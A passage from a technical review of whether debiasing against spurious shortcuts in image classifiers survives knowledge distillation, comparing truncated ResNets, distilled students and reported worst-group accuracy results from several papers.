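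The probe offsets part of the saving from truncation because Uselis and Oh do not pool the feature maps. After stage 3 of a ResNet-50, the probe has 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 inputs, or about 0.4 million weights for two classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would need about 200 million weights, more than the whole network has, so truncation would require some form of pooling.

How much smaller the truncated model is depends on which layer is best. On CelebA, the best ordinary probe came after stage 2 of a ResNet-50. Truncated there, the model would have about 2.2 million weights including the probe, a fifth as many as the ResNet-18 students in the distillation experiments. On Waterbirds, the best layer was probably the output of stage 4 before averaging. Cutting there removes only the averaging step, which has no weights, and the larger probe makes the model slightly bigger than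 the original.

Truncation also requires choosing a layer, which took group labels on both datasets. An early cut will usually lower average accuracy somewhat, since accuracy on familiar images tends to peak near the end of the network. Nobody seems to have compared a truncated network with a distilled student of the same size, though the experiment would be easy.

### Does debiasing survive distillation?

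The students discussed so far learned from teachers chosen for their robustness. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) showed in *Teacher's pet* that ordinary distillation can raise average accuracy while making a model worse on the classes where it already does poorly. When a ResNet-34 learned from another ResNet-34 on ImageNet, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points compared with training on the labels alone, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 2.6 points. For a ResNet-18 student, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 3.6 points with the ResNet-34 teacher and by 1.0 with a ResNet-50 teacher.

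Whether distillation harmed the worst class depended on the data. On CIFAR-100, the worst class improved by 3.3 points. When Lukasik and colleagues removed images so that the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, the worst class lost 1.5 points, although the average still rose by 2.2. With the same imbalance on CIFAR-10, the worst class gained 4.4 points, so rarity alone does not explain the losses.

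They attribute this to the student copying the teacher's confident mistakes. They measured a signed margin, the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. They sorted the 100 classes of the thinned dataset into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. The average margin was negative in five of the sets, and the student was generally less accurate than its teacher on those five. They used test images for this because a large teacher tends to classify its training images correctly, which hides its weaknesses.

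Lukasik and colleagues' remedy was to give the teacher less influence on groups where it does badly, for instance by relying more on the true labels there. DEDIER gives the teacher more influence on images that its readout gets wrong, so it needs a teacher that is reliable on those images. However, the image experiments of Lukasik and colleagues concern hard and rare classes, not groups defined by a shortcut.

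*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* directly tests how distillation affects shortcuts. Distillation made little difference to worst-case accuracy averaged across images and text, but the results for images alone are less favourable. The image results cover ordinary training and three debiasing methods, including DFR, with teachers and students in five sizes (18 to 152 layers for ResNets).

The smallest students had a lower WGA when they learned from a teacher than when they trained directly with the same debiasing method. The loss was 0.5, 1.6, 3.3, 7.5 and 1.9 points as the teacher grew from the smallest size to the largest. (This assumes the printed differences are direct training minus distillation, which fits the paper's description.) Direct training gave a higher WGA in 13 of the 15 combinations of teacher and student size. Distillation raised accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.2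 points with the smallest teacher and 2.5 with the largest, so selecting these students by average accuracy would have favored the distilled ones.

Many of the differences are small, and the averages don't show how the individual methods did. Lee and Lee's plain distillation beat a directly trained GroupDRO student on Waterbirds. Still, a user who has the data and group labels to debias a small model directly should try that before distillation.

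*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* also compares three ways to narrow the difference between teacher and student. The figures combine images and text and are the difference, in points, between the student's shortcut gap and the teacher's, where the shortcut gap is ordinary accuracy minus worst-case accuracy.

| Distillation method | Difference from the teacher's gap |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 12.7 |
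| Better training data | 8.2 |
| A chain of successively smaller students | 9.9 |
| Student starts with the teacher's weights | 11.5 |

Better data helped most, but for images this meant datasets with equally represented groups, which require group labels. The method in the last row helped least. It starts a smaller student with the teacher's first few layers, much like truncating the teacher and then continuing to train it. This doesn't test truncation as Uselis and Oh use it, because the layers weren't chosen for their robustness and were trained further.

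The study's comparison of layers gives some support to matching the student's layers to the teacher's. On familiar data, the student's layers resembled the teacher's at similar depths. On data where the shortcut failed, the middle and later layers diverged, so a student can agree with its teacher on most training images without reproducing how the teacher processes the rare ones. The experiments mainly used distillation from final outputs, so the poor results for small students do not show that layer-by-layer distillation would also fail.

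*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a paper on statistical estimation rather than shortcuts, notes that a teacher's systematic errors can degrade the student. It points out that common countermeasures, such as softening the teacher's outputs, filtering them by confidence and combining several teachers, all still train the student to imitate. DEDIER's image weights don't change that goal either.
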